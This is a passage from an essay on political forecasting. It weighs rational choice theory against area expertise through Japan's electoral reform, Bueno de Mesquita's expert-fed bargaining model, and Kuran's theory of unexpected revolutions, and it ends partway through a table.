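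The amended model still predicts that turnout will fall if voting becomes more burdensome and D stays the same. But it can't predict how many people will vote in a given country unless somebody measures D there. So the theory may be better at predicting whether turnout will rise or fall than at predicting its initial level, and a change of rules is a fairer test of it than a single election.

Defenders of rational choice theory conceded a good deal. Dennis Chong, quoted by Cohn, wrote that "a theory cannot be rejected because of disconfirming facts" and can only be replaced by a better theory. This may be a sound rule for choosing a scientific research program, but it would not reassure a forecaster, who can always use a base rate instead of a theory. Cox (1999), in *The Empirical Content of Rational Choice Theory*, was less apologetic. Cox argued that Green and Shapiro's book could show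 that particular studies had faulty methods, but that its design could not support a claim that the whole approach had contributed nothing. Cox also argued that evidence had confirmed some propositions specific to rational choice.

John Ferejohn and Debra Satz defended the search for universal theories but allowed that a mechanism might govern only certain kinds of choices. The India specialist Ashutosh Varshney similarly said in The Harvard Crimson's *Area Studies vs. Rational Choice* that rational choice is excellent for deductive puzzles but has trouble with mass mobilization. If they are right, the theory should work best for professional politicians who want to keep their seats and know the rules well.

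Shapiro's standard for judging theories was the closest to a forecaster's. In a later newspaper essay, *A Model That Pretends to Explain Everything*, Shapiro complained that game theorists cannot say who will win an election, why some negotiated transitions to democracy succeed, or whether countries will go to war. Shapiro preferred to build generalizations from evidence and test them by their predictions, but named none in the essay that can answer these questions either.

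### Who governed Japan

A BBC journalist told the Japan specialist Arthur Stockwin that journalists there panicked whenever Japanese politics came up and searched for an idea to connect the few facts they had. Stockwin writes in *Japanese Politics* that they often settled on clichés, such as that Japan is a "consensus society". Scholars on both sides of the dispute rejected such explanations.

Chalmers Johnson, an American specialist on Japan and China, had published the leading account in *MITI and the Japanese Miracle* (1982). In Johnson's view, elite officials in the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) and other ministries chose which industries to promote and steered money and technology toward them, while politicians mostly protected the officials from interference. Johnson traces the officials' authority to the prewar servants of the emperor and to the samurai, and quotes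 a legal scholar's judgment that in Japan "a rule of bureaucrats prevails". But his theory was about institutions. Johnson (1988) attributed Japan's economic success to policy and criticized Western thinkers who dismissed it as a product of a unique culture.

In *Japan's Political Marketplace*, J. Mark Ramseyer and Frances McCall Rosenbluth (1993) reached almost the opposite conclusion about who was in charge. They used the idea that a principal gives a task to an agent, who may have different aims. They argued that ordinary members of parliament from the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), which governed from 1955 to 1993, controlled the party's leaders. The party in turn kept the decisions of officials, and even judges, close to what it wanted.

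Most people who watched Japanese ministries at work saw officials drafting the laws and politicians approving them. This seems to favor Johnson, but it could happen even if the politicians held the power. Suppose that policies run from 0, which the party likes best, to 10, which the ministry likes best. The party can overrule the ministry, but doing so is as bad for the party as a policy of 2. A ministry that expects this will propose 2, and the party will accept. The ministry writes every law and the party never objects, although the party gets nearly everything it wants. If the party had no power, it would also never object, but the policy would be 10. To tell the two situations apart, a researcher has to find out what each side wanted.

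A year after the book appeared, Johnson and E. B. Keehn attacked it in "A Disaster in the Making: Rational Choice and Asian Studies", which Walt (1999) cites as an example of the critical literature. They accused rational choice theorists of imposing American assumptions on Japan instead of studying how the country worked. Johnson repeated the charge in the title of a 1997 reply to Bates, *Preconception vs. Observation*. The charge of ignorance fits this book badly, because Ramseyer grew up in Japan and attended Japanese schools, and the book is full of facts about Japanese districts, careers and courts. Both sides had plenty of local data but disagreed about what it meant.

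Some later events supported Ramseyer and Rosenbluth's theory. In 1998, after a series of banking failures and scandals, politicians took bank supervision away from the Ministry of Finance, which would be surprising if officials ruled them. This doesn't prove that politicians had the same power in 1960. However, Tatebayashi (1995) observed that while the theory was gaining supporters on the question of who governed Japan, it could not convincingly explain the country's unusual economic performance, which was what had interested Johnson. Yoshiro Miwa and Ramseyer (2003), in *Capitalist Politicians, Socialist Bureaucrats*, went further and denied that there had been an interventionist growth policy. They argued that voters did not want one, so the government never tried it.

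### What the electoral theory implied

The other half of Ramseyer and Rosenbluth's argument was easier to test. Before 1994, as Reed (1997) explains in *Japan*, most lower house districts had between three and five seats. Each voter chose one candidate, and in a district with four seats the top four candidates won. In 1993 there were 511 seats in 129 districts, so a party needed about two seats per district for a majority. The LDP therefore had to run several candidates against one another in the same district.

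The LDP also had to divide its votes evenly among its candidates. In a four-seat district, for example, it might have 48% of the vote and three candidates, while four opposition candidates get 13% each. If each LDP candidate gets 16%, the party wins three seats. If one popular candidate takes 30% and the others 9% each, it wins only one. Neither the party's label nor its program could help voters choose among three LDP candidates, so each candidate needed a separate group of loyal supporters.

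Ramseyer and Rosenbluth derived much of Japanese party politics from this problem. Candidates built *kōenkai*, personal support organizations that kept voters loyal with favors and social events. They joined LDP factions, which supplied money and backed different candidates in the same district. They specialized in the committees of the party's Policy Affairs Research Council, so one could claim credit for farm subsidies and another for roads. According to the Japan Center for International Exchange, the reformers of the 1990s also blamed multi-seat districts for weakening the local party and encouraging factions, and agreed that Japan had to abolish them.

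The new system had 300 districts with one seat each and 200 seats that parties won in proportion to their votes. Voters had two votes, one for a candidate and one for a party. The LDP no longer had to run its members against one another. According to Stockwin's summary, Ramseyer and Rosenbluth's theory implied that factions, personal support organizations and the policy council would rapidly decline. The reform was close to an experiment, since the country, its people and its habits stayed the same.

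Steven Reed's *Structure and Behaviour* (1990) had supplied another prediction. Under the old rules, a district with n seats tended to have n + 1 serious candidates. Supporters of a candidate who is certain to finish lower than that have a reason to switch, because their votes would be wasted, and parties have a reason not to run the candidate. A four-seat district should have five serious candidates, and a one-seat district should have two. The one-seat case is Duverger's law, named after the French political scientist Maurice Duverger, who observed that elections in single-seat districts favor two-party systems.

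### What happened to factions and support groups

The first election under the new rules, in 1996, confirmed one simple implication, that parties would run only one candidate per district. The ACE Project, an online encyclopedia of elections, described this as the clearest difference from the old system. In the past, when too many people wanted the LDP's nomination, the party had often let them run as independents and then admitted the winner. This was now risky, because the rivals could split the vote or accept another party's help.

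The larger changes came more slowly. Ellis Krauss and Robert Pekkanen, in *The Rise and Fall of Japan's LDP* (2011), found that factions, *kōenkai* and the policy council all outlived the reform. Their approach, historical institutionalism, explains institutions partly by how they developed and who came to depend on them. A politician who had spent twenty years building a support organization was unlikely to dissolve it when the original reason for it disappeared, since a local following still helped in beating the other party. The Japan Center for International Exchange describes, for example, how Fukushirō Nukaga won the LDP nomination in the new Second District of Ibaraki, north of Tokyo, an area where he had been very strong since 1983.

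Although *kōenkai* survived the reform, *Electoral Reform and the Costs of Personal Support in Japan* used campaign finance data to show that their number fell considerably between the old electoral system and the new one. Krauss and Pekkanen also found that the role of party leaders had changed. In 2005 Prime Minister Junichiro Koizumi denied the LDP nomination to members who had voted against privatizing the post office and ran new candidates against them. A leader could threaten members more credibly when there was one nomination per district. Most LDP factions did not announce that they would disband until 2024, thirty years after the reform, and the immediate cause was a scandal over unreported funds.

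In *Japan Transformed* (2010), Rosenbluth and Michael Thies put more weight on the changes. They argued that the new rules pushed politicians to seek broad majorities and made them less dependent on business interests. Rosenbluth was defending a theory she had helped create, but the two books disagree less about the facts than one might expect. The factions had weakened, which a theorist can cite as support, but they still existed, as a historical institutionalist can point out.

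How well the theory predicts therefore depends on the question. In 1994, a forecaster who trusted it would have predicted with great confidence, and correctly, that the LDP would run a single candidate in nearly every district at the next election. The same forecaster would have done badly on whether the LDP would still have organized factions in 2004, and someone who knew only that old organizations tend to last would have done better. The theory predicted the direction of change but gave no way to calculate its speed.

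### How many parties

Japan also moved slowly toward two parties afterward. According to the ACE Project, the number of competitive candidates per single-seat district was lower in 2000 than in 1996, but the opposition remained divided. The following figures for the two largest parties' seats come from a Chinese-language study of the new system's effect on parties, *日本眾議院新選舉制度對政黨體系形成之影響*.

| Election | LDP | Second-largest party | All seats | Combined share |
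|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 239 | 156 | 500 | 79% |
| 2000 | 233 | 127 | 480 | 75% |
| 2003 | 237 | 177 | 480 | 86% |
| 2005 | 296 | 113 | 480 | 85% |

These shares are weaker evidence than they look. In 1990, under the old rules, the LDP and the Socialists together already held about 80% of the seats. The totals also include the proportional seats, which Duverger's law doesn't cover.

A better measure is the effective number of candidates or parties, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared vote shares. Two candidates with half the votes each give 1/(0.25 + 0.25) = 2, and three with 50%, 30% and 20% give 1/(0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04), or about 2.6. Using this measure, Takeshi Kohno (2013) concluded that Duverger's law was working in Japan up to the 2009 election, when the Democratic Party of Japan took power from the LDP. But in 2012 the Democrats fell to 57 seats, barely ahead of a new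 party with 54. According to a thesis by Kenichi Ebisutani, Reed and a coauthor judged in 2018 that Japan was only halfway toward Duverger's law.

Some local rules help explain why it stopped there. A candidate could stand both in a single-seat district and on a party's proportional list. The ACE Project describes districts where the candidates who finished first and third entered parliament while the one who finished second did not. That chance gives a third candidate good reason to stay in the race. Small parties could also survive in elections to prefectural assemblies, some of which still had districts with many seats. This is consistent with the reasoning behind Duverger's law, since politicians were responding to incentives, but a forecaster who knew only that Japan had adopted single-seat districts would have overestimated the shift toward two parties.

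### Japan after 1990

Johnson's account also gave people reason to expect that Japan's officials would keep the economy growing or soon repair it, since it credited the country's growth to their skill and the same ministries were still in charge. The National Interest's *Making Sense of Japan* criticizes a group of influential writings that described the Ministry of Finance as the directing center of the world's most advanced economy and predicted that Japan's economy would be larger than America's by the end of the century. It quotes Johnson and Keehn on Japan's "ascendancy" over the global economy.

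By then, Japanese share and land prices had collapsed. Growth averaged only about 1% a year in the 1990s, and in 2000 the Japanese economy was about half as large as the American one at market exchange rates. *Revisiting the Revisionists*, published by the free-market Cato Institute, argued that events had refuted four writers within a few years, and named Johnson first.

Those critics had political reasons to enjoy the failure, and the charge is partly unfair to Johnson. The expectation that Japan would overtake the United States by 2000 came from the whole group of writings, the most confident of which was by the journalist Eamonn Fingleton. That expectation also doesn't follow from the claim that officials govern, because a ministry strong enough to direct an economy can direct it badly. Someone could believe everything Johnson wrote about the 1950s and still have predicted the slump.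 But few readers did, and detailed knowledge of how the ministries worked didn't stop them from assuming that a long success would continue. The theorists hadn't predicted the slump either.

### Analytic narratives

Bates had hoped that theorists and specialists would stop choosing sides, and in 1998 he published *Analytic Narratives* with Avner Greif, Margaret Levi, Jean-Laurent Rosenthal and Barry Weingast to show how. Philippe Mongin (2017), in a handbook chapter also called *Analytic Narratives*, identifies two principles of the approach. Researchers combine historical narrative with formal analysis because they expect the two together to solve problems better than either could alone, and they take the formal part from theories of rational decision, especially game theory. They read the sources to learn who the actors were, what they wanted and what they could do, then build a game with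 these features, solve it, compare the solution with the record and revise the game.

Greif's chapter on medieval Genoa is a good example. Two rival groups of clans had fought for control of the city, and in 1194 the Genoese hired an outsider, the *podestà*, to govern for a year with soldiers of his own. Greif asked why he didn't seize power and why the clans stopped fighting. In the model, the *podestà* is strong enough to tip the balance against whichever clan attacks first but too weak to defeat both together. The city also paid him at the end of his term, so he risked losing his pay if he took sides. A theorist could not have derived these arrangements from the assumption of rationality, since Genoa might have tried many others. But a historian who knew all the arrangements Genoa adopted might still not have seen why the *podestà*'s limited strength mattered.

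Jon Elster, a philosopher and social scientist who had earlier done much to promote rational choice, reviewed the book at length in *Rational Choice History: A Case of Excessive Ambition* (2000). He doubted that the people in these histories had made the complicated calculations in the models, and found too little evidence of what they had believed and intended. He also objected that the models treated groups as single persons and left little room for emotion or confusion. The five authors answered that they did not assume their models were true. They asked whether the assumptions and further implications fitted the known facts, and invited critics to offer a better explanation. In *Analytic Narratives Revisited* (2000), Bates, Greif and colleagues added that people had long accepted rational models of events that recur often or can be measured, but had thought it impermissible to apply them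 to big, one-off events.

Elster's objection is harder to answer for prediction than for explanation, because someone who already knows that the clans stopped fighting can adjust the players and payoffs until peace is the solution. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, who had taught at Rochester, was already avoiding this problem by forecasting with a bargaining model that took its inputs from country experts.

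### Who won

Graduate students in the early 2000s often heard that the theorists had defeated area studies. In *Area Studies and Comparative Politics* (2022), Thomas Pepinsky, a Southeast Asia specialist at Cornell, argued that a world in which area studies had won would look much like the present one. He wrote that one no longer heard much about rational choice, and that mathematical models were still a small part of the study of foreign political systems. Political scientists were eagerly using knowledge of particular countries to comment on events such as the Russian invasion of Ukraine. Pepinsky's important reservation was that statistical research had displaced much of the qualitative work that the older specialists did.

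The ambitions of the 1990s have faded too. In 1996 the methodologist Gary King wrote that scientists should try to show that "context makes no difference whatsoever". In a 2025 post, *Comparative Politics Needs Area Studies, and Area Studies Needs Comparative Politics*, Pepinsky could think of nobody who would still defend this as the goal of the field, and called the rational choice revolution "mostly unsuccessful". The post introduces a study in which Pepinsky, Jordan Gans-Morse and Daniel Gingerich analyzed about 4,500 journal articles from 1980 to 2020 and surveyed members of the American Political Science Association. They found that researchers had moved from theory toward evidence, from data on many countries toward studies of one country or region, from whole societies toward smaller units such as individuals, and from description toward measuring causes.

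These changes brought political scientists closer to area studies, but they don't show that specialists predict better. A researcher may measure very accurately how a cash payment affected turnout in one Mexican state and still be unable to predict who will win the next Mexican election. Meanwhile, the psychologist Philip Tetlock had begun to score regional specialists' forecasts, a test that neither side had required of its own members.

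## A bargaining model fed by country experts

Bueno de Mesquita has published forecasts from his rational choice model since the 1980s. The model applies the same theory to Iran, an Italian wage dispute or a corporate merger. But it can't forecast anything until people who know the case supply numbers, so its record could count in favor of general theory, local knowledge or both.

### What the experts supply

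The analyst begins by turning the question into a scale, usually from 0 to 100, on which each point is a possible outcome. Experts then list everyone who will try to influence the decision, including advisers, lobbyists and protesters, and give each of them three numbers. Bueno de Mesquita (2011), in *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices*, defines them roughly as follows:

- Position is the outcome that the actor currently advocates, which may differ from what it privately wants.
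- Influence is how well the actor could persuade others if everyone tried as hard as they could.
- Salience is the priority that the actor gives to the issue. Bueno de Mesquita (2009), in *The Predictioneer's Game*, a talk about his book of the same name, asked listeners to imagine that President Obama phoned them during the lecture. Anyone who would leave the room to answer finds the call more salient than the lecture.

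These numbers mostly describe the actors and their aims. Rules, shared expectations and the latest events affect the forecast only if the experts account for them when choosing the numbers. For instance, the experts would have to reflect the Belgian king's power to refuse a resignation in the number they give for his influence.

Suppose three parties are negotiating what percentage of a budget gap to close with new taxes. Each party's weight is its influence multiplied by its salience.

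| Party | Position | Influence | Salience | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | 10 | 100 | 0.5 | 50 |
| Centrists | 40 | 60 | 0.5 | 30 |
| Socialists | 80 | 90 | 0.8 | 72 |

The model first finds the weighted median, the position at which the weights, added up from the low end of the scale, pass half their total. The weights total 152, so half is 76. The Conservatives have 50, and adding the Centrists makes 80, so the weighted median is the Centrists' position, 40. This position would win a weighted vote against any other. For example, it beats position 80 by a weight of 80 to 72. Putting every outcome on one scale avoids the voting cycles described above, provided that each actor prefers outcomes closer to its own position.

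Suppose a different expert puts the Conservatives' salience at 0.4 instead of 0.5. Their weight falls to 40, the position of 40 loses to 80 by 72 to 70, and the weighted median moves to 80. The weighted mean, which averages the positions in proportion to each party's weight, moves only from about 49 to about 52. Few experts could say with confidence whether a party's salience is 0.4 or 0.5, yet the choice moves the weighted median by 40 points. Bueno de Mesquita handles this by running the model many times with randomly varied inputs and reporting a range. The range shows a client how sensitive a forecast is to its inputs, but someone still has to know the country well enough to narrow it.

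### How the actors bargain

The weighted median is only the starting point. In the older version of the model, which produced most of the famous forecasts, every actor next considers whether to challenge each of the others. A simplified calculation shows the idea. Let winning a challenge be worth 1, losing −1 and doing nothing 0, and leave out the model's adjustment for actors who like or dislike risk. The model treats the opponent's salience, s, as the probability that the opponent will resist. If P is the chance of beating an opponent who does resist, the challenger's expected gain is

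s[P − (1 − P)] + (1 − s).

P is the share of the total weight, including that of third parties, that favors the challenger's position over the opponent's. In the full model, P also depends on how strongly each actor prefers one position to the other, but this makes no difference when the Socialists face the Centrists. If the Socialists challenge the Centrists, the Conservatives side with the Centrists, so P is 72/152, or about 0.47. The Socialists' expected gain is 0.5(0.47 − 0.53) + 0.5, or about 0.47. The Centrists' expected gain from challenging the Socialists is 0.8(0.53 − 0.47) + 0.2, or about 0.24.

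Since both parties expect to gain, they clash. In *Unravelling Bueno de Mesquita's Group Decision Model*, Scholz, Calbert and Smith infer from his publications that the actor with the smaller expected gain then gives way, and that an actor who loses to several others makes the smallest move available. On this reading, the Centrists move to 80 and the Conservatives, who lose to both other parties, move to 40. The new weighted median is 80.

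Here the theory adds something the experts didn't supply. Their numbers put the balance at 40, but the model forecasts 80 because the Socialists care a great deal and the Centrists may not resist. But the result still depends on local judgments. If the experts had put the Centrists' salience at 0.6, the forecast would still be 80, while at 0.7 the Socialists would give way instead and all three parties would end up at 40.

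Bueno de Mesquita introduced a more elaborate model in 2009. Its actors don't know whether a rival prefers coercion to compromise, or would fight back if coerced, and they revise their beliefs as they bargain. Experts supply a fourth number, resolve, which runs from 0 for an actor who refuses any compromise to 100 for one who would accept any deal. Bueno de Mesquita acknowledges that the model also needs "arbitrary heuristic rules", including one that determines when the bargaining ends. Assuming that actors are rational often leaves several possible equilibria, so a forecaster who wants a single answer has to add such rules.

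### Rebuilding the model

Scholz, Calbert and Smith, who worked for the Australian defence department, had to reconstruct the older model because its computer code belonged to Bueno de Mesquita's former firm. He maintained that he had published enough of the mathematics for anyone to build a close version. The three researchers found errors and inconsistent notation in his publications, and had to combine several publications to get a working program.

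They tested it on an example Bueno de Mesquita had published in 1994, about how many years European governments would wait before applying emission standards to medium-sized cars. Germany, the Netherlands, Denmark and Luxembourg wanted four years, Belgium, Ireland and Greece wanted seven, and France, Italy and the United Kingdom wanted ten. His model predicted 8.35 years, or 9.05 if the governments were willing to negotiate a little longer. The actual delay was 8.83 years. The weighted mean of the inputs is 7.4, so in this case the bargaining rounds brought the forecast much closer to the actual delay.

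The median can also jump with these same expert inputs, not only with invented numbers. Before any bargaining, the weighted median is seven years, by a margin of less than 1% of the total weight. If the experts had put Greece's salience at 60 out of 100 instead of 70, the median would have been ten years.

Scholz and colleagues matched the general pattern of two of the three graphs in Bueno de Mesquita's 1994 example. They concluded that the third contained an error, because their results for Luxembourg matched the graph he had labeled as the Netherlands. But their results for an example from a 1997 article were very different from his. Their forecasts for the car standards also did not settle on one value. The median was 8.4 years after the first round, 9.9 after each of the next four, and then 7.4, 8.8 and 9.6 after the sixth, seventh and eighth. The seventh-round forecast was almost exactly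 right, but the sixth was off by more than a year.

Another difficulty was a parameter for the probability that nothing changes if an actor makes no challenge. Bueno de Mesquita had set it to 1 in some publications and 0.5 in others, and the choice changed which governments expected to gain from a challenge. Some of these problems may come from a wrong guess about how the original program worked. Even so, three specialists couldn't reliably reproduce the published forecasts from the published theory, which makes it hard to credit the theory with the forecasting record. Scholz and colleagues add that he had never published how he collected and interpreted the experts' information.

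### Khomeini's succession and the CIA's evaluation

The best-known forecast appeared in a 1984 article on Iran's future after Ayatollah Khomeini. Bueno de Mesquita concluded that Ali Khamenei and Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani had the ability to dominate Iranian politics, with a slight advantage to Khamenei. Khomeini died in June 1989. Khamenei succeeded him as supreme leader, and Rafsanjani became president that August.

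This forecast was impressive, especially because in 1985 the clerics responsible for the succession chose another man, Hussein-Ali Montazeri, whom Khomeini dismissed only a few months before dying. However, Khamenei was already president in 1984 and Rafsanjani was speaker of parliament, so someone who simply expected the most prominent officials to remain powerful could have named the same two men.

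Stanley Feder, a CIA political analyst who worked with the model, provided a larger body of evidence in evaluations published in 1995 and 2002. Bueno de Mesquita cites them as showing that the model was about 90% accurate in more than 1,700 cases, although in the 2009 talk he said more than 1,200. The CIA's own analysts supplied the inputs.

The 90% figure counts forecasts that were "on target", meaning close to the actual outcome. Kesten Green, who compared game theorists with role-players, pointed out in 2002 that the analysts' own predictions were also on target about 90% of the time. Bueno de Mesquita replied that Green had left out a stricter measure, the "bull's eye", which the model hit in about 60% of cases, twice as often as the analysts. On this account, the model rarely corrected a badly mistaken view at the CIA, but it often made a roughly correct view precise.

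He also reports that the model and the analysts disagreed about half the time, and that the model was right when they did. These figures can't all come from the same cases judged by the same standard. If the model was right and the analysts wrong in half of all cases, its success rate would be 50 percentage points higher than theirs. The reported gap is about 30 points for bull's eyes and roughly zero for forecasts on target. Bueno de Mesquita himself writes that the meaning of the 90% figure is less clear than he would like, since most of the assessments don't explain how accuracy was measured.

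Philip Tetlock objected that a 90% hit rate is no achievement if the questions are as easy as predicting dry weather in Phoenix. In *Judging Judgment*, Bueno de Mesquita (2010) answered with a list of questions the CIA had used the model to answer. They included whether the Italian government would fall over the indexing of wages, what position Pakistan would take on the Soviet occupation of Afghanistan, and whether the coup in the Soviet Union would succeed. These questions were important, and most were not obviously easy. But the CIA has kept secret when it asked them, so outsiders can't estimate how uncertain the answers were at the time. The evaluations also didn't produce a Brier score or similar measure that would allow a comparison with base rates.

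### Later forecasts about Iran

In the 2009 talk, Bueno de Mesquita also made testable predictions about Iran. He expected the country to produce enough weapons-grade fuel to show that it could make a nuclear bomb, but to stop short of building one. He expected President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad and Khamenei to lose power to the Revolutionary Guard and to more moderate clerics, and thought Khamenei would step down, probably in about two years.

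Iran didn't build a bomb in those years, but it enriched uranium only to about 20%, far below weapons grade. The Revolutionary Guard did become more powerful. Khamenei, however, was still supreme leader more than a decade later. The model that had favored him in 1984 was therefore badly wrong about his departure, which was the most specific of these political predictions. (In the same talk Bueno de Mesquita correctly predicted that the Copenhagen climate summit, two months later, would produce an agreement without force.)

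Bueno de Mesquita also described an August 2007 briefing to the National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for the American intelligence agencies. The model's results, based on data from council staff, contradicted the council's new assessment of Iran's nuclear program. The official in charge argued with him, but wrote two days later to admit to having an opinion and no way to defend it. Later that year the council reversed its assessment and concluded that Iran had stopped working on a weapon. The agencies had also obtained new intelligence in the meantime, so it's unclear whether the model changed anyone's mind. The episode does illustrate Bueno de Mesquita's advice to examine both the model and the experts' views when they disagree.

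### The European Union test

*The European Union Decides* (2006), by Robert Thomson and three colleagues, made a more open comparison. It tested Bueno de Mesquita's older model against others, including models of vote trading and of the EU's formal procedures. The data covered 162 issues on which EU members had to agree, with experts' estimates of each member's position and how much the member cared about the issue.

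The older model did much worse than it had at the CIA. Christopher Achen, one of the four editors, found that the weighted mean of the members' positions, calculated from the experts' numbers, did as well as or better than any of the more complex models.

Bueno de Mesquita later used the same data to test his newer model. He objected that EU members deal with one another constantly and trade votes, whereas he had designed his models for negotiations where someone might use coercion. On 125 of the issues the EU already had a policy to return to if talks failed, so he considered the other 37 a fairer test. Experts had estimated resolve for nine additional issues, but on the rest he had to set everyone's resolve at 50.

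The table shows how far each method's forecasts were from the outcomes on the 100-point scale, when all members had equal influence. The median error comes first and the mean error second.

| Method | Nine issues with resolve data | 37 issues without an existing policy | All 162 issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer model | 7.7 / 8.9 | 8.2 / 16.9 | 12.7 / 22.8 |
| Older model | 18.5 / 21.5 | 10.0 / 29.4 | 20.5 / 30.2 |
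| Weighted median | 20.0 / 29.4 | 5.0 / 19.8 | 20.0 / 28.2 |
| Weighted mean | 12.5 / 11.8 | 8.6 / 19.4 | 14.4 / 22.5 |

All four methods have large mean errors on the full set. If outcomes had been spread evenly over the scale, always answering 50 would have given a mean error of 25. The real outcomes were probably less even, so this is only a rough comparison, but it suggests that the experts' numbers left much of the result undetermined.

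The older model had a larger mean error than the weighted mean in every column. It did worse on average even on the 37 issues that Bueno de Mesquita considered more suitable, so the EU's cooperative habits can't fully explain the result. The weighted mean may have done well because it changes little when one estimate is slightly wrong, and because it tends to fall between the extremes, where negotiators often compromise.

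The newer model's results support the theory more. It roughly tied with the weighted mean over all 162 issues and had a mean error 2 to 3 points lower on the two smaller sets. But nine issues are very few, and Bueno de Mesquita chose the subsets and ran the tests himself, years after the decisions. A different bargaining model, which Gerald Schneider and two colleagues tested in 2010, had a mean error of 19.5 over all 162 issues, 3 points lower than the weighted mean's. So bargaining theory can probably improve on the weighted mean, though not by much in the EU.

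On the nine issues, the newer model's accuracy depended heavily on the experts' estimates of resolve. With those estimates, its mean error was 8.9, about 3 points lower than the weighted mean's. When Bueno de Mesquita replaced them with 50 for every member, the model's error rose by about 13 points to about 22, nearly twice the weighted mean's.

### How much the theory added

Bueno de Mesquita explained how he uses experts in a reply to *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011), an essay on the poor record of expert predictions. He asks experts only for current information, such as who wants to influence a decision and how much power they have, not for their predictions. The model then uses this information to produce a forecast. He regards expertise as an unusual store of facts, and sees no reason why experts should also be good at drawing conclusions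 from those facts. He adds that his students have collected the inputs from the internet without interviewing any experts.

Facts and judgments are harder to separate than this suggests. Nobody can look up whether a cleric's influence is 60 or 70. An expert who already expects the cleric to win may choose the higher number, and the model's forecast will then partly repeat the expert's own. Students working from news reports make the same kind of judgment with less experience.

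Still, Feder's comparison is good evidence that the model's accuracy didn't come only from the analysts' knowledge. The same analysts supplied the model's inputs and made the competing predictions, so something in the procedure must have helped the model score twice as many bull's eyes.

The model's accuracy may not have come from the bargaining theory. Tetlock, whose remarks Bueno de Mesquita quotes, suspected that the model might accomplish "no more than what averaging routinely does". An analyst who has to list every actor, rate them all and combine the ratings by a fixed rule may do better than one who thinks about the crisis as a whole, whatever the rule is. Achen's result for the EU fits this explanation. Bueno de Mesquita answers that even the weighted mean depends on theory, because influence and salience were chosen as measures on theoretical grounds. This is a fair point, but choosing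 what to ask the experts is a smaller role for theory than deducing the outcome, and most of the accuracy comes from the experts' answers.

In the same exchange, the economist Robin Hanson complained that Bueno de Mesquita had not entered open contests against a wide range of rivals. Bueno de Mesquita mentioned a competition that an American defense agency organized in 2003, in which about six quantitative methods answered the same questions about al-Qaeda over two years. He said his model had won and cost the least. Hanson replied that a contest among a few quantitative methods didn't show how the model would do against forecasters who combine many kinds of evidence.

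Bueno de Mesquita has also tried the newer model with almost no local knowledge. *Judging Judgment* describes a test on about 100 countries in which he used only data from 1980. Each government's position was its score on a 100-point scale from autocracy to democracy, and he based its influence on the size of its economy. He estimated salience and resolve from general theories about how leaders stay in power. The model then predicted every country's score for each year from 1981 to 2008, and he compared its errors with those of a forecast of no change after 1980.

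| Period | Model's mean error | Mean error when assuming no change |
|---|---|---|
| 1981–1990 | 16 | 8 |
| 1991–2000 | 20 | 26 |
| 2001–2008 | 19 | 29 |

This is the closest his work comes to deduction from first principles, and the later results are better than a skeptic would expect. But he ran the test after the outcomes were known, with a model he finished long after the wave of democratization around 1990, so he could have made choices that suited what had happened. The model also predicted the changes too early, as the theory of Japanese electoral reform had, so for the first ten years a forecaster would have done better without it.

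## Revolutions that both sides missed

The wave of democratization that Bueno de Mesquita's model had predicted too early reached Eastern Europe in 1989. Between June 1989 and January 1990, communist parties lost or gave up their monopoly on power in Poland, Hungary, East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Bulgaria and Romania. Hardly anyone had predicted this, either from general theory or from long study of these countries. The Arab uprisings of 2011 were a similar surprise.

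### Before 1989

In *Now out of Never* (1991), the economist Timur Kuran cites many earlier views in his account of why the revolutions came as a surprise. In November 1979 the American political scientist Jeane Kirkpatrick insisted that communist systems could not evolve on their own. Her argument was a variant of a general theory by the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who had suggested that communism weakens the ties of family, religion and profession through which people might organize a revolt.

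People who knew the region well did little better. The British historian Timothy Garton Ash had written about Poland for years. In June 1989, after an agreement there had led to partly free elections, he wrote that almost no one had imagined the government and society could bridge the gulf between them so quickly. That spring the political scientist Vladimir Tismaneanu had published an article on the political crisis in Romania, but Romania was the last of the six countries to rise up. The Soviet dissident Andrei Amalrik had asked in the title of a 1969 essay whether the Soviet Union would survive until 1984. He expected a war with China to destroy it, but it lasted until 1991 and fell without such a war.

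Theorists of international relations had to explain why they had not foreseen the end of the Cold War, especially after the historian John Gaddis published a long essay on that failure in 1992. In *Prediction, Explanation, and the Soviet Exit from the Cold War*, Singer admitted that many colleagues might prefer to change the subject, but thought that would be "unseemly".

East Germans had not seen it coming either. Kuran arranged for a survey in early 1990 to ask them whether, a year earlier, they had expected such a revolution. Only 5% said yes, and 76% said it had taken them completely by surprise. Even the 5% may be too high, because the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found in 1975 that people who know an outcome tend to exaggerate how likely they had thought it was.

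### Kuran's theory

*Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) presented a theory of such surprises in April 1989, shortly before the governments began to fall. It used three older cases: the French Revolution, the Russian Revolution of February 1917 and the Iranian Revolution. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah of Iran fled, a CIA study called his position very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive the unrest. Lenin said in Switzerland at the start of 1917 that his generation would be dead before the revolution came to Russia. These people had every reason to judge correctly, and some had excellent information.

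Kuran's explanation is that people who dislike their government often pretend to support it, which he calls preference falsification. The Czech playwright Václav Havel had described a greengrocer who puts a sign saying "Workers of the world, unite!" among his onions and carrots. The greengrocer doesn't care about the slogan, but he would get into trouble without it. His neighbors do the same, so each of them sees a street full of apparent supporters.

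In the 1989 paper, a person choosing a side considers two things: the rewards and punishments that come with a public position, and the discomfort of lying about a private one. The person ignores any effect on who governs, since one individual can hardly change that. Here is a simplified version of the calculation. Let x be the person's private opinion, from 0 for a firm supporter of the government to 1 for a firm opponent. Let S be the share of people the person expects to side openly with the opposition, and let c be how much the person minds lying. Siding with the opposition is worth S + cx, and siding with the government is worth (1 − S) + c(1 − x). The person joins the opposition if

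S ≥ 0.5 + c(0.5 − x).

The right-hand side is the person's threshold. Someone with x = 0.8 and c = 1 will join once 20% of the population has done so. Someone who dislikes the government equally but minds lying half as much (c = 0.5) will wait for 35%.

*Now out of Never* shows how much a single threshold can matter. For two societies of ten people each, the table gives the percentage of the population that must already be protesting before each person will join.

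| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society A | 0 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 100 |
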